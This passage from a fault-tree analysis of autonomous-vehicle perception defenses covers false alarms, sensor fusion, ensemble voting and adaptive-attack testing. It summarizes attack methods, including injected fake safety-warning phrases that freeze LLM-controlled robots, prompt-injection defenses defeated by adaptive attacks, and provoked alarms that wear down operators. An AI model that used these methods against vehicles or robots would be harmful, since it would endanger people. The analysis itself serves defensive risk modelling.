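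Switching off a sensor does no immediate harm but removes a backup. Andersson and Dán's method estimates the probability that each sensor is under attack and disables the suspected ones. If a vehicle brakes when either its camera or its radar reports an obstacle, it ordinarily misses an obstacle only when both the camera (F1) and the radar (R1) make an error, which gives the cut set {F1, R1}. After a false alarm has disabled the camera, R1 alone causes a miss, so the false alarm and R1 form a new cut set.

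*Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) measured the effects of needless recovery in simulated drones. In a 15 km/h wind with no attack, three detectors each raised false alarms in 15–20% of missions (three or four out of 20). The drones then made unnecessary maneuvers, which delayed their missions by more than 10% on average. A method that checked for errors over four time steps before acting reduced false alarms to 5% of missions (one out of 20) and the delay to about 1%. Although the samples are small, the link to wind suggests a branch for "wind AND false alarm in wind", with a higher value on exposed routes.

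A supposedly safe response can also be dangerous. Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024), in *SpecGuard*, point out that a drone that lands after an alarm may come down in a hazardous place or where the attacker can take it. They also tested an earlier recovery method on a drone with a minimum altitude of 25 m. When they attacked one of the drone's sensors, the method prevented a crash but kept the drone flying at 15 m. The attack was real, so the test doesn't show how the method would behave after a false alarm, but it does show that "recovery active" shouldn't count as a safe state in the tree.

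*RESCUE* (2026) calculates how high the false alarm rate can be before responding to alarms stops being worthwhile. It studies robots that restart a task when a monitor predicts failure. Restarting saves time if the attempt would have failed, but wastes the work already done if it would have succeeded. In one test, the monitor caught 87.9% of failures, but its false alarm rate was 7.25%, and intervening was worthwhile only below 1.01%. Acting on the alarms was therefore worse than never intervening, by the equivalent of 0.08 resets per completed task.

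The opposite approach is to make the response so mild that false alarms hardly matter. *Chameleon* (2026) protects vehicle software against attacks that corrupt its memory. After an alarm, it replaces the suspicious part of the software with a machine-learning model that imitates that part's normal behavior. If the alarm was false, the vehicle deviates only slightly from its course. This wouldn't work as well for a camera, because a model of normal behavior can't predict whether there is a pedestrian ahead.

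Filters on language models also raise false alarms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses filters to block attempts to obtain dangerous information. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, its newer system wrongly refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of real use, while its first version had raised refusals by 0.38%. In the newer system, a check that needs little computation screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate check. A false alarm from the first check uses some computing time but doesn't block the user. Measuring such small rates takes a lot of data. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 0.38% increase was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

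The benefit and the harm need separate scores, whatever the response. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) scores a monitor of a car's perception system on "safety gain", the improvement in safety, and "availability cost", the performance lost to unnecessary interventions. The two scores correspond to separate top events in a tree.

### What needless braking has caused on real roads

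Three NHTSA investigations show what happens when vehicles brake for no apparent reason. None of these vehicles braked because of an attack detector, so the investigations do not show how often a detector would cause needless braking.

NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers Daimler trucks, and NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) covers two Honda models. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers Tesla cars that slowed down while using cruise control or driver assistance, which is separate from their emergency braking:

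| Manufacturer | Vehicles covered | Vehicles with reports | Reports of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daimler | 250,000 | 347 | 24 |
| Honda | 295,125 | 475 | 3 |
| Tesla | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 |

The Daimler reports also include 13 that allege an injury and one with a fatality, although the same document lists zero deaths. The Tesla cars had by far the most reports and no known collisions. They typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds without stopping completely, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA found that the cars behind had not come close enough for a collision. It closed the investigation in June 2026, but noted that this did not rule out a safety defect.

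Daimler stated that the vast majority of its false activations were very short and slowed the truck by only 5 mph. The Tesla cases typically involved a larger loss of speed, so Daimler's typical activation can't explain the difference in crashes. A few much harder stops may account for most of the harm. The tree should therefore have separate leaves for brief and prolonged braking, because averaging them together would obscure the dangerous cases.

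The 7% obtained by dividing 24 by 347 is not a reliable estimate of how often needless stops cause a crash, because people are more likely to report an incident that ends in a crash and nobody knows how many needless stops went unreported. The Tesla figures are also a poor guide to driverless vehicles, which have no driver to press the accelerator.

Many Tesla drivers reported the braking on sunny days with shadows on the road. That would make the braking a conditional error. A detector that flags unusual images could have the same weakness, and G2 would then need an AND gate over "shadows on the road" and "false alarm in such shadows".

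### Alarms that an attacker provokes

If a vehicle stops whenever its detector raises an alarm, an attacker can stop it by triggering the detector. *Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks* (2017) describes this problem in drones. A drone that hovers when it loses its radio link is easier to capture, because an attacker can keep it in place by jamming the signal.

Triggering a detector may be easier than fooling a classifier. *SoK* explains that a phantom vehicle created in a car's lidar data with laser pulses will make the car brake only if it appears very close, which is difficult with current equipment, or persists and moves so that the car's software predicts a collision. An input only has to be unusual to trigger an anomaly detector, so it doesn't need to resemble a vehicle.

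Waiting for three flagged images in a row makes false alarms rarer but offers little protection against those an attacker provokes, because the attacker can leave a suspicious pattern in view for as long as necessary. A6 therefore needs its own value, which the analyst can't derive from G2.

*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes experiments on simulated robots controlled by language models. The attacker provokes alarms by inserting phrases that sound like safety warnings. Some robots froze, some called a human operator unnecessarily, and others kept acknowledging the warning and waiting. The models could not reliably distinguish fake warnings from real ones under any of the instructions the researchers gave them. A robot that ignored all such phrases would be immune to the attack but would miss genuine warnings, so the threshold problem appears here too.

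Provoked stops can also distort the data used to build the tree. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) reports an attack that, in tests on a real autonomous vehicle, caused an emergency stop indistinguishable from an ordinary fault. If a fleet's fault records include such stops, an analyst who relies on those records will assign values that are too high to the fault leaves and too low to the attack leaves.

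### Alarms that people ignore

*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* also warns of a "cry-wolf" effect, where operators who get too many false alerts learn to ignore them. *LSRE* mentions that excessive alarms can lead drivers to disengage the system. If only one alarm in 1,000 is genuine, an operator who ignores them all is right 99.9% of the time and has little reason to change until there is a real attack.

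N therefore depends on the threshold as well. In the following example, an operator has to confirm each alarm before the vehicle responds, and the two ways of missing an attack are independent:

| Threshold | Attacks the detector misses | Alarms the operator ignores | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20% | 5% | 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% |
| Low | 5% | 40% | 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% |

Although the detector finds more attacks at the lower threshold, the vehicle stops fewer. If N were fixed at 5%, the tree would show the lower threshold stopping 90% of attacks, which would wrongly make it look like the better choice.

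An attacker can exploit this by provoking alarms until the operator stops responding, then putting up the pattern that hides an obstacle. To model this attack, the analyst replaces N with an OR gate over "ignored because of ordinary false alarms" and "ignored because of provoked alarms". The provoked alarms then contribute to both top events, first needless stops and later a failure to brake.

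## Sensor fusion and ensembles: shared failures and disagreement

As the trees for a camera and a radar showed, the combination rule determines which top event the redundancy protects against. The size of the effect depends on how often the sensors or models fail together.

### Combination rules for sensors

Suppose a vehicle has two sensors that err independently, and each misses a share m of real obstacles and reports a phantom obstacle on a share f of clear roads. If the vehicle brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses a real obstacle only when both sensors do, with probability m². On a clear road, one phantom is enough to make it brake, so it brakes with probability 2f − f². If the vehicle brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, it misses a real obstacle with probability 2m − m² and brakes on a clear road with probability f².

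With three sensors, the vehicle can brake when at least two report an obstacle. It then misses an obstacle if exactly two sensors miss it, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do: 3m²(1 − m) + m³ = 3m² − 2m³. With m = 5% and f = 2%, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule for braking | Obstacles missed | Result | Needless braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor only | m | 5% | f | 2% |
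| Either of two | m² | 0.25% | 2f − f² | 3.96% |
| Both of two | 2m − m² | 9.75% | f² | 0.04% |
| Two of three | 3m² − 2m³ | 0.725% | 3f² − 2f³ | 0.12% |

With two sensors, braking when either reports an obstacle lowers the miss rate but nearly doubles the false-alarm rate, and braking only when both report one does the reverse. Two-out-of-three voting lowers both rates, but it needs a third sensor and misses almost three times as many obstacles as braking on either of two reports.

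Real sensors rarely have equal error rates. If the camera reports phantoms on 2% of clear roads and the radar on 10%, and these errors are independent, a car that brakes on either report will brake needlessly on 2% + 10% − 0.2% = 11.8% of clear roads. A second sensor that often reports phantoms can therefore make needless braking much more common, even if it rarely misses an obstacle.

### The matching attack branches

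The rule also determines how many sensors an attacker has to fool. The trees need four attack events:

- HC: the attacker hides an obstacle from the camera, by the physical or the digital attack.
- HR: the attacker hides an obstacle from the radar.
- PC: the attacker makes the camera's classifier report a phantom.
- PR: the attacker makes the radar report a phantom.

An attack on one sensor can also coincide with an ordinary error by the other. As before, F1 and R1 are ordinary misses by the classifier and the radar, and G1 and R2 are their ordinary phantoms. These are the cut sets that include an attack on a sensor:

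| Rule for braking | Failure to brake | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor reports an obstacle | {HC, HR}, {HC, R1}, {F1, HR} | {PC}, {PR} |
| Both report an obstacle | {HC}, {HR} | {PC, PR}, {PC, R2}, {G1, PR} |

Under the first rule, spoofing one sensor creates a phantom obstacle. Under the second, blinding one sensor hides a real obstacle.

The sets that combine an attack with an ordinary error show how much protection remains against an attacker who can fool only one sensor. Suppose an attacker always hides an obstacle from the camera. If the vehicle brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, the attack succeeds only when the radar also misses it, which happens 5% of the time. If the vehicle brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, the attack always succeeds, just as it would without the radar.

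### Voting and shared errors

When three classifiers vote on the same camera image, the two-out-of-three formula applies to their errors. If each is wrong on 5% of images and their errors are independent, the vote is wrong on 3 × 0.05² − 2 × 0.05³ = 0.725% of images.

Now suppose that about a fifth of each classifier's errors are common to all three. On 1% of images, all three are wrong together. On the rest, each is wrong independently 4% of the time, which keeps its total error rate at about 5%. The vote's error rate is then:

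0.01 + 0.99 × (3 × 0.04² − 2 × 0.04³) = 1.46%

The vote is wrong twice as often as it would be if the classifiers' errors were independent. Adding more classifiers would reduce only the independent errors, so the error rate could never fall below 1%.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures this loss with redundancy effectiveness, the actual improvement from voting divided by the improvement it would bring if failures were independent. In the example, this is (5 − 1.46) / (5 − 0.725) = 83%.

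Real ensembles can do much worse. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) tested three classifiers of German traffic signs with error rates of 5.8%, 2.6% and 1.9%. If their errors had been independent, at least two would have been wrong on only 0.3% of images. The majority vote was wrong on 2.1%, which gives a redundancy effectiveness of about 42%. The best classifier alone did slightly better than the vote, but redundancy effectiveness doesn't show this because it compares the vote with the average member.

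A better voting rule recovered some of the benefit. It added up the probabilities that the classifiers assigned to each sign, giving more weight to classifiers that made fewer dangerous mistakes. This lowered the error rate to 1.6%. It also reduced dangerous confusions, such as reading a limit of 30 as 80, to 11, compared with 17 for the best classifier.

Weights can also remove the redundancy altogether. The best classifier had a weight of 0.573 out of 1, so if each classifier casts its whole weight for one sign, the best one always outvotes the other two. A tree for this kind of vote should have a single leaf, because a 2-out-of-3 gate would show protection that doesn't exist. (The paper lists an accuracy of 97.13% for this vote and 98.13% for the best classifier. With these weights the two should be equal, so one figure is probably a misprint.)

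Voting among language models can fail in the same way. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Redundancy can be worthwhile even when many failures are shared. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48 programs written by AI agents on a million inputs. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times, about two-thirds fewer. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed less than once, so nearly all of its remaining failures were shared.

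### Gains in ordinary accuracy

For object detection, the benefit depends on both the models and the rule. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, combined up to five detectors on 2,000 camera images from a driving simulator. They scored each combination by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false detections:

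| Detectors combined | Keep what any detector reports | Keep what at least half report | Keep what all report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| 2 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.521 |
| 4 | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.493 |
| 5 | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.410 |

The best single detector scored 0.588, so the best combination in the table improved on it by only 0.021. Adding the fifth detector, which was the weakest, lowered the score under every rule.

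Nagao and Machida also calculated upper and lower limits on reliability that hold for any voting rule. For each image, they listed every object that was present or that any detector reported. With five detectors, at least one detector was right about 95.6% of these objects, and all five were right about 62.8%. Reaching the upper limit would require knowing which detector to believe each time. Braking whenever any detector reports an object avoids most misses but accepts every detector's phantoms, so it doesn't reach that limit.

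In one comparison of 21 pairs of object detectors, those with different architectures tended to complement each other better. FCOS and SSD had the highest share of objects that at least one of the two got right, at 92.9%, while pairs from the YOLO family reached about 85%. But the lowest share, 84.2%, belonged to SSD and YOLOv5n, which also have different architectures. An analyst therefore has to measure how often the chosen models fail together rather than infer it from their designs.

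### How attacks turn separate errors into shared ones

A pattern that fools one classifier often fools others, an effect researchers call transfer, because classifiers trained on similar images rely on similar features. An attacker who knows that the vehicle uses an ensemble can also look for a pattern that fools several classifiers at once. Errors that would be independent on ordinary images then happen together.

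The tree shows this with a common-cause leaf, which stands for one event that defeats several members. For the physical attack on three classifiers, the leaf A2 becomes:

C2 OR 2-out-of-3(A2a, A2b, A2c)

C2 means that the pattern exploits a weakness common to at least two classifiers. A2a, A2b and A2c each mean that it fools one particular classifier for an unrelated reason. The minimal cut sets are {A1, C2}, {A1, A2a, A2b}, {A1, A2a, A2c} and {A1, A2b, A2c}. The first contains only one successful deception, even though the ensemble appears to force the attacker to fool two classifiers separately.

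The individual leaves must exclude the shared errors. In the voting example, each individual leaf is set to 4% and the common-cause leaf to 1%. If an analyst left the individual leaves at 5%, the tree would count the shared errors twice and give 1.72% instead of 1.46%.

Ordinary errors need a separate common-cause leaf under F1. For example, three classifiers may all miss pedestrians in fog, but that is weak evidence of how well an attacker's pattern transfers between them. If only two of the three have similar designs, a leaf for that pair is more accurate than one for the whole ensemble.

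### How well fusion resists attack

Researchers often recommend sensor fusion as a defense without testing it. *SoK* reviews 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, of which 16 propose defenses that involve several sensors, but only seven examine attacks on fusion itself. *SoK* attributes this partly to a belief that redundancy automatically provides security, and partly to the cost of experiments with several synchronized sensors.

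Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, tested six models that combine a camera with lidar. They put adversarial patches into the camera images and left the lidar data unchanged. A patch on the road lowered one model's mean average precision from 0.824 to 0.353 and another's from 0.886 to 0.553, but barely affected the other four. A patch on an object worked against all six, lowering their average confidence that the object was there from 0.728 to 0.156. The tree should therefore have separate leaves for patches on the road and on objects.

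The same tests also show why manufacturers want fusion. Without an attack, the six fusion models scored between 0.724 and 0.886, compared with 0.519 for a camera-only model. One of the two models vulnerable to the road patch still scored higher under attack than the camera-only model did without an attack. Patches placed on objects also affected the fusion models slightly less, reducing confidence by 79% on average, compared with 90% for the camera-only model.

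Radar made even less difference in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested two fusion models for detecting objects and three for estimating distances. Strongly blurring the camera image lowered the precision of both object detectors by about 25%, while removing 70% of the radar points lowered it by only about 3%.

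Zhou and colleagues describe the object detectors as comparatively robust to radar attacks, but a model whose detections hardly change when it loses its radar data can't be relying on that data much when the camera fails. They explain that such models commonly identify possible objects in the camera image first, then keep only the radar data that matches them. If the camera misses an obstacle completely, the radar can't add it back. In a tree for such a model, {HC} remains a minimal cut set, even though the vehicle has two sensors.

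These models all merge the sensors' data inside one network, so the tests don't show how a vehicle would perform if its camera and radar each made a separate decision. If such a vehicle brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker who wants to hide the obstacle has to fool both sensors or wait for an ordinary error.

A coordinated attack could achieve this, so HC and HR aren't necessarily independent, and neither are PC and PR. *SoK* simulated the second pair by inserting matching fake pedestrian data into camera images and lidar scans. In the example shown, the system accepted the phantom with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car. The simulation assumed that an attacker could produce such data, which would be difficult on a real road. The camera's contribution is also unclear, because *SoK* calls its detector, PointPillars, a fusion model but elsewhere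 lists it among lidar-only systems. The result supports including a leaf for coordinated attacks but gives no basis for its value.

### How well ensembles resist attack

The record of ensembles as a defense is poor when the attacker adapts to them. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retested a defense that shows a model several versions of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers:

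| Image collection | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, standard attack | Robust accuracy, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 61.8% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.1% | 47.9% | 13.6% |

Transfer was an important part of the adaptive attack. The defense's way of combining predictions made it hard to attack directly, but images that fooled a simpler version of the model often fooled the full version too. The ensemble's members all belonged to one network, so this test shows how easily closely related members fail together. Separately trained models might do better. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) had likewise found that an ensemble based on transforming the input was less robust than expected against adaptive attacks.

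Combining different kinds of models doesn't guarantee robustness either. In *CARE*, Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) used 15 attack methods to test ensembles that detect malware, spam and network intrusions. Some of the ensembles combined neural networks with decision trees. The researchers concluded that ordinary ensembles aren't reliably more robust than single models and that adaptive attacks easily defeat simple ensembles. Adversarial training against a weighted mix of attacks worked better.

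Voting also amplifies errors if each member is wrong more than half the time, even when attacks don't transfer between members. If an attack fools each of three classifiers independently in 60% of cases, it fools at least two of them in 3 × 0.6² − 2 × 0.6³ = 64.8% of cases.

Gao and colleagues measured error rates near this point, with three classifiers wrong on 53%, 43% and 45% of images under a strong attack. Even if these errors were independent, at least two classifiers would be wrong on 45% of images, so a majority vote would be no better than the best classifier. The team still found that ensembles withstood attacks better than single models, particularly with weighted probabilities, which can let one confident classifier overrule two uncertain ones. A 2-out-of-3 gate can't represent that rule, so the analyst should measure the error rate of the whole ensemble and model the ensemble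 as a single leaf.

### Faults that redundancy introduces

Combining sensors or models adds steps, each of which can fail even without an attacker. As with preprocessing, the leaves for these failures count only while the defense is on.

In late fusion, the system typically treats two sensors' reports as the same object if their positions overlap enough. If a camera has shifted in its mount, its report of a pedestrian may no longer match the other sensor's. A vehicle that brakes only when the reports match then fails to brake, although both sensors detected the pedestrian.

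An experiment by Nagao and Machida gives an idea of the effect. They ran the same detector on images from five cameras, a central one and others mounted up to 60 cm to either side, and judged the results by what the central camera could see. The central camera alone scored 0.522. With all five cameras, the score fell to 0.387 when a detection from any camera counted and to 0.308 when all had to agree. The cameras were in their intended positions, so a system that corrected for those positions would probably do better, but one whose correction is wrong could have the same problem.

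Sensor fusion also requires measurements taken at nearly the same time. Cameras typically take 30 to 60 images a second and lidar makes 10 to 20 scans, so the system pairs measurements with similar timestamps. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of wrong pairings by delaying one sensor's data. Delaying lidar by a single scan, or 0.1 seconds at ten scans a second, lowered the precision of car detection by up to 88.5%. Delaying the camera by three images lowered the accuracy of tracking cars by 73%.

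In simulated driving, the delays led to both collisions and phantom braking, so the timing error belongs in both trees. It needs two leaves, one for an accidental delay and one for an attacker who manipulates the timestamps. Under early fusion, either alone can cause the top event, even if both sensors work perfectly.

Disagreement is a different kind of fault, because the vehicle may have no rule for resolving it. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) tested pairs of neural networks whose combined output is "undecided" whenever they disagree. Even if two sensors each miss only 5% of obstacles, independently, they disagree about 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of them. A vehicle that brakes when the result is undecided will brake if either sensor reports an obstacle, while one that continues will brake only if both do. A tree that treats "undecided" as harmless would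 omit most of the errors, so each undecided outcome needs a branch for what the vehicle does next.

Three classifiers can also fail to reach a majority. If one outputs "pedestrian", another "cyclist" and the third "clear road", no answer has two votes, although two classifiers have detected an obstacle. For braking, voting first on whether there is any obstacle solves this problem. For traffic signs, Gao and colleagues used the answer of one fixed classifier when there was no majority, but they chose the least accurate of the three. Under such a rule, the tree needs a separate leaf for that classifier's errors, joined with "no majority" under an AND gate.

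Redundancy also adds computation. If one classifier takes 15 ms per image, running three in turn adds 30 ms, during which a car at 50 km/h travels another 0.4 m. This distance goes into the late-braking leaf, as the preprocessing delay does. Running the classifiers in parallel avoids most of the delay but needs more hardware, and the vote must still wait for any classifier that could change the result. If the software instead waits for all three, each becomes a single point of failure, because a crash in any one can block the decision.

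## Estimating the values at the leaves

Some leaf values are easy to measure. To find out how often a classifier misses obstacles in ordinary images (F1), an engineer runs it on such images and counts the misses. The success of an attack (A2 or A4) is harder to measure because it also depends on the testers' skill and effort, and a weak attack makes a defense look stronger than it is.

### Adaptive attacks

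The value for a defended model has to come from an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines this as an attack built after the defense is complete, using knowledge of how it works. Only the threat model, which states what the attacker knows and can change, restricts the attack. If engineers later modify the defense, they need a new adaptive attack.

The same paper suggests trying several attacks on each image and counting a success if any of them fools the classifier. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on 30 of 100 images and another fools it on 25 of the others. The stronger attack alone has a success rate of 30%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 55%.

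*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack, a popular suite of four attacks with fixed settings. The fixed settings make results easier to compare, but the suite can't adapt to a particular defense. It is a sensible first test, and an adaptive attack should follow it.

The paper's AutoAttack evaluation used 1,024 images, so a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The choice of attack can change the estimate far more. Under Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attack, an ensemble's robust accuracy was 51 points lower than under the standard attack.

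### The record of published defenses

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarizes the early history. Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods and showed that attackers could evade all of them. *Obfuscated Gradients* then examined nine defenses from a leading 2018 conference. Seven only hid the information attackers use to calculate pixel changes, and the researchers circumvented all seven.

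In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented 13 more defenses, although the developers had already tried adaptive attacks. A developer's own adaptive test is therefore weak evidence for a leaf value, and a test by outsiders who want to break the defense is better evidence.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that most papers proposing defenses "are quickly shown to be incorrect". In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues counted more than 30 peer-reviewed defenses that had turned out to be ineffective. They also tried to run the code from 211 papers on defenses and succeeded with only 46. Most of the failures were due to outdated software libraries and missing documentation. An analyst who wants to retest a published defense may therefore have to rebuild it first.

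Defenses for language models have a similar record. Many target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or email that an AI agent reads. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten such defenses. Five kept the success rate of a fixed attack on one agent close to its minimum, but an adaptive attack got past four of those five.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compared adaptive and non-adaptive versions of three attacks against eight defenses. The adaptive version did at least as well in 16 of the 24 cases but worse in the other eight, so testers should run both versions and use the higher success rate.

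Whether people or algorithms are the better testers also depends on the component. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that simple algorithms break defenses of image classifiers far more effectively than people do. With language models, human experts still found attacks where automated methods had failed.

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) concludes that researchers made the same mistake in privacy, where they used only fixed attacks to test defenses against the reconstruction of training data.

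Retests can also be wrong. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) found that Zhang and colleagues' original attack changed pixels by up to 20 times the permitted amount, so the resulting estimate of almost no robustness was too pessimistic. The robust accuracies of 10.9% and 13.6% that they give elsewhere presumably include a correction. The note also reports that even attacks within the limit often changed an image so much that people misread it too. An analyst has to decide whether to count such cases as failures of the classifier.

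### Lower and upper limits on attack success

An attack test gives a lower limit on the attacker's chance of success, because a better attacker might succeed where the testers failed. Some defenses also have a mathematical proof that gives an upper limit. Randomized smoothing, for example, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. For some images, this guarantees that no change below a certain size can alter the result.

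Suppose an adaptive attack fools a smoothed classifier on 35% of test images, and the proof guarantees a correct answer on 40%. An attacker can then fool the classifier on at most 60%, so A4 lies between 35% and 60% for that test set. The guarantee covers only small changes, typically smaller than people would notice, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*. It therefore helps little with A2, where the attacker can use a large printed pattern.

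Most defenses have no such proof, and their benefit is easy to overestimate. Their side effects in ordinary driving are easier to measure because the tests don't require inventing an attack. Suppose a detector misses 10% of attacks in its developers' tests but 60% of adaptive attacks, and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. If the tree uses the developers' figure, the detector appears to stop 90% of attacks instead of 40% with the same false alarm rate, so its benefit is overstated relative to its side effects.

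In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues (NIST, 2025) cite a proof that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly. So if a detector appears almost perfect against attacks that the best classifiers can't withstand, the test was probably too weak.

Estimates can also err in the other direction, because attacks that work on image files may fail on the road, as Wang and colleagues found when they tested published attacks on commercial vehicles. The value for A2 should therefore come from physical tests, and the value for A4 from digital ones.

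### From errors per image to hazards per hour

Fooling a classifier doesn't necessarily cause an accident. *SoK* traces how errors spread through a vehicle's software and lists the conditions for each step. An error may have to last for several images, outweigh the other sensors, and occur when it would change the vehicle's plan. For a collision or hard braking, the real or phantom object must also be close. In a tree, these conditions become inputs to an AND gate.

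In the braking example, suppose an obstacle becomes visible at 60 m and the vehicle is traveling at 50 km/h, with a stopping distance of 18 m. The vehicle then has 42 m, or about three seconds, in which to detect the obstacle. At 30 images a second, that gives the classifier 90 chances, and one detection is enough to trigger braking. The other values are also assumptions:

| Step | Assumption | Rate per hour |
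|---|---|---|
| Images showing an obstacle | 4 obstacles, 90 images each | 360 |
| Images in which the classifier misses it | 2% of images | 7.2 |
| Obstacles missed until it is too late to stop | 0.5% of obstacles | 0.02 |
| Obstacles still in the way when the vehicle arrives | 10% of those missed | 0.002 |

The vehicle hits an obstacle about once every 500 hours. The 0.5% in the third row doesn't follow from the 2% in the second, because the same error rate per image can produce very different collision rates. If misses were independent between images, the classifier would almost never miss an obstacle in all 90. If it missed the same 2% of obstacles in every image and always detected the rest, there would be a collision every 125 hours.

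The engineer therefore has to record whole approaches to obstacles and count those in which detection came too late. With 10 late detections in 2,000 approaches, the observed rate is 0.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.24% to 0.92%. If there are no late detections in n approaches, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence, so showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million approaches with no late detections.

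Tracking also changes the values for attacks. Suppose the vehicle brakes only after detecting an obstacle in three consecutive images, and an attack has an independent 80% chance of hiding the obstacle in each image. Over 90 images, the vehicle has a 44% chance of detecting the obstacle three times in a row, so the attack succeeds in only 56% of approaches. If the chance of hiding the obstacle in each image rises to 90%, the attack succeeds in 92% of approaches.

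For phantoms, tracking can help the attacker. *SoK* notes that a tracker can turn an error that appears in only some images into a continuous one. The same success rate per image can thus lead to very different values in the two trees.

### Testing outside the training conditions

Tests on ordinary images can miss a defense's side effects. For instance, Lechner and colleagues adversarially trained driving models on summer and winter images, and the models couldn't drive safely in fall or at night.

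*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) splits robustness into resistance to attacks and resistance to natural variation, such as sensor noise or a changed environment. Engineers have to state how much of each the system needs. If they consider attacks irrelevant, they must justify this to a team of experts. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) makes the same distinction and names a separate benchmark for each kind. RobustBench measures resistance to attacks, so a good result on it doesn't show how well a model works under natural variation such as snow.

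An engineer should run the defended and undefended models on the same unusual images, because only the difference between them is a side effect of the defense. Real images of rare conditions are scarce, so engineers often alter ordinary ones, for example by adding artificial fog. Testing on altered images can reveal a weakness, but the measured error rate may differ from the rate in real fog.

Some conditions will remain untested. Suppose a vehicle misses 1% of obstacles in tested conditions, and 2% of the obstacles it encounters are in untested conditions. F1 is 0.98% if it misses none of the obstacles in untested conditions and 2.98% if it misses all of them. Using 1% for every condition would hide this uncertainty.

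The tests also need to use the version of the model that will run in the vehicle. To save memory and computing time, engineers often store a model's parameters with fewer digits, which is called quantization. According to NIST, the lower precision can amplify errors and make the model easier to attack. Robust accuracy measured before quantization may therefore be higher than the robust accuracy of the model in the vehicle.

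### Attack share and intervals

Nobody can measure the attack share for a vehicle that isn't on the road yet, and it is hard to measure even for one that is. But some companies can count attacks. For example, the NIST taxonomy reports that ID.me, which verifies identities by face recognition, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020.

In another case from the taxonomy, researchers looked at 4,600 samples that a phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. This 2.2% rate applies to the uncertain samples, not to all web pages. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring, so values based on sophisticated attacks may not describe typical attackers.

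An interval shows the uncertainty in a leaf's value better than a single guess does. Suppose an attacker has put a pattern on between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000 obstacles, and such attacks succeed 30% to 90% of the time. The share of obstacles that the vehicle misses because of an attack is then between 3 in 100 million and 9 in 100,000, a factor of 3,000. Better attack tests could reduce this factor to 1,000 at best, because the rest comes from uncertainty about how many obstacles carry a pattern.

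If a manufacturer inspects three million encounters and finds no attacks, the attack share is probably below one in a million. This holds only if the inspection would have caught an attack, and only until attackers change their behavior.

### Low, medium and high

When even an interval would be guesswork, experts can rate values as low, medium or high. In the Gridshield study, Soltani and colleagues combine the ratings in each minimal cut set as follows:

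- Probability = the lowest probability among the set's failures
- Effort = the highest effort among the set's attack steps

In the set {HC, R1}, an attacker hides an obstacle from the camera and the radar happens to miss it. If HC takes medium effort and R1 has a low probability, the set has medium effort and low probability. A set without attack steps has effort "none". A set without failures has probability "certain", meaning it causes the top event whenever the attacker completes every step.

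Soltani and colleagues don't convert the ratings into numbers, because the results could look more certain than they are. They also consider a rule such as "low effort plus low effort equals medium effort" arbitrary. With reliable data, they would multiply the probabilities and add the efforts.

Another advantage of the minimum is that it never underestimates the probability that a set of failures will happen together. That probability can't be higher than the probability of the least likely failure, even if the failures have a common cause. Multiplying the probabilities can give an underestimate if the failures aren't independent.

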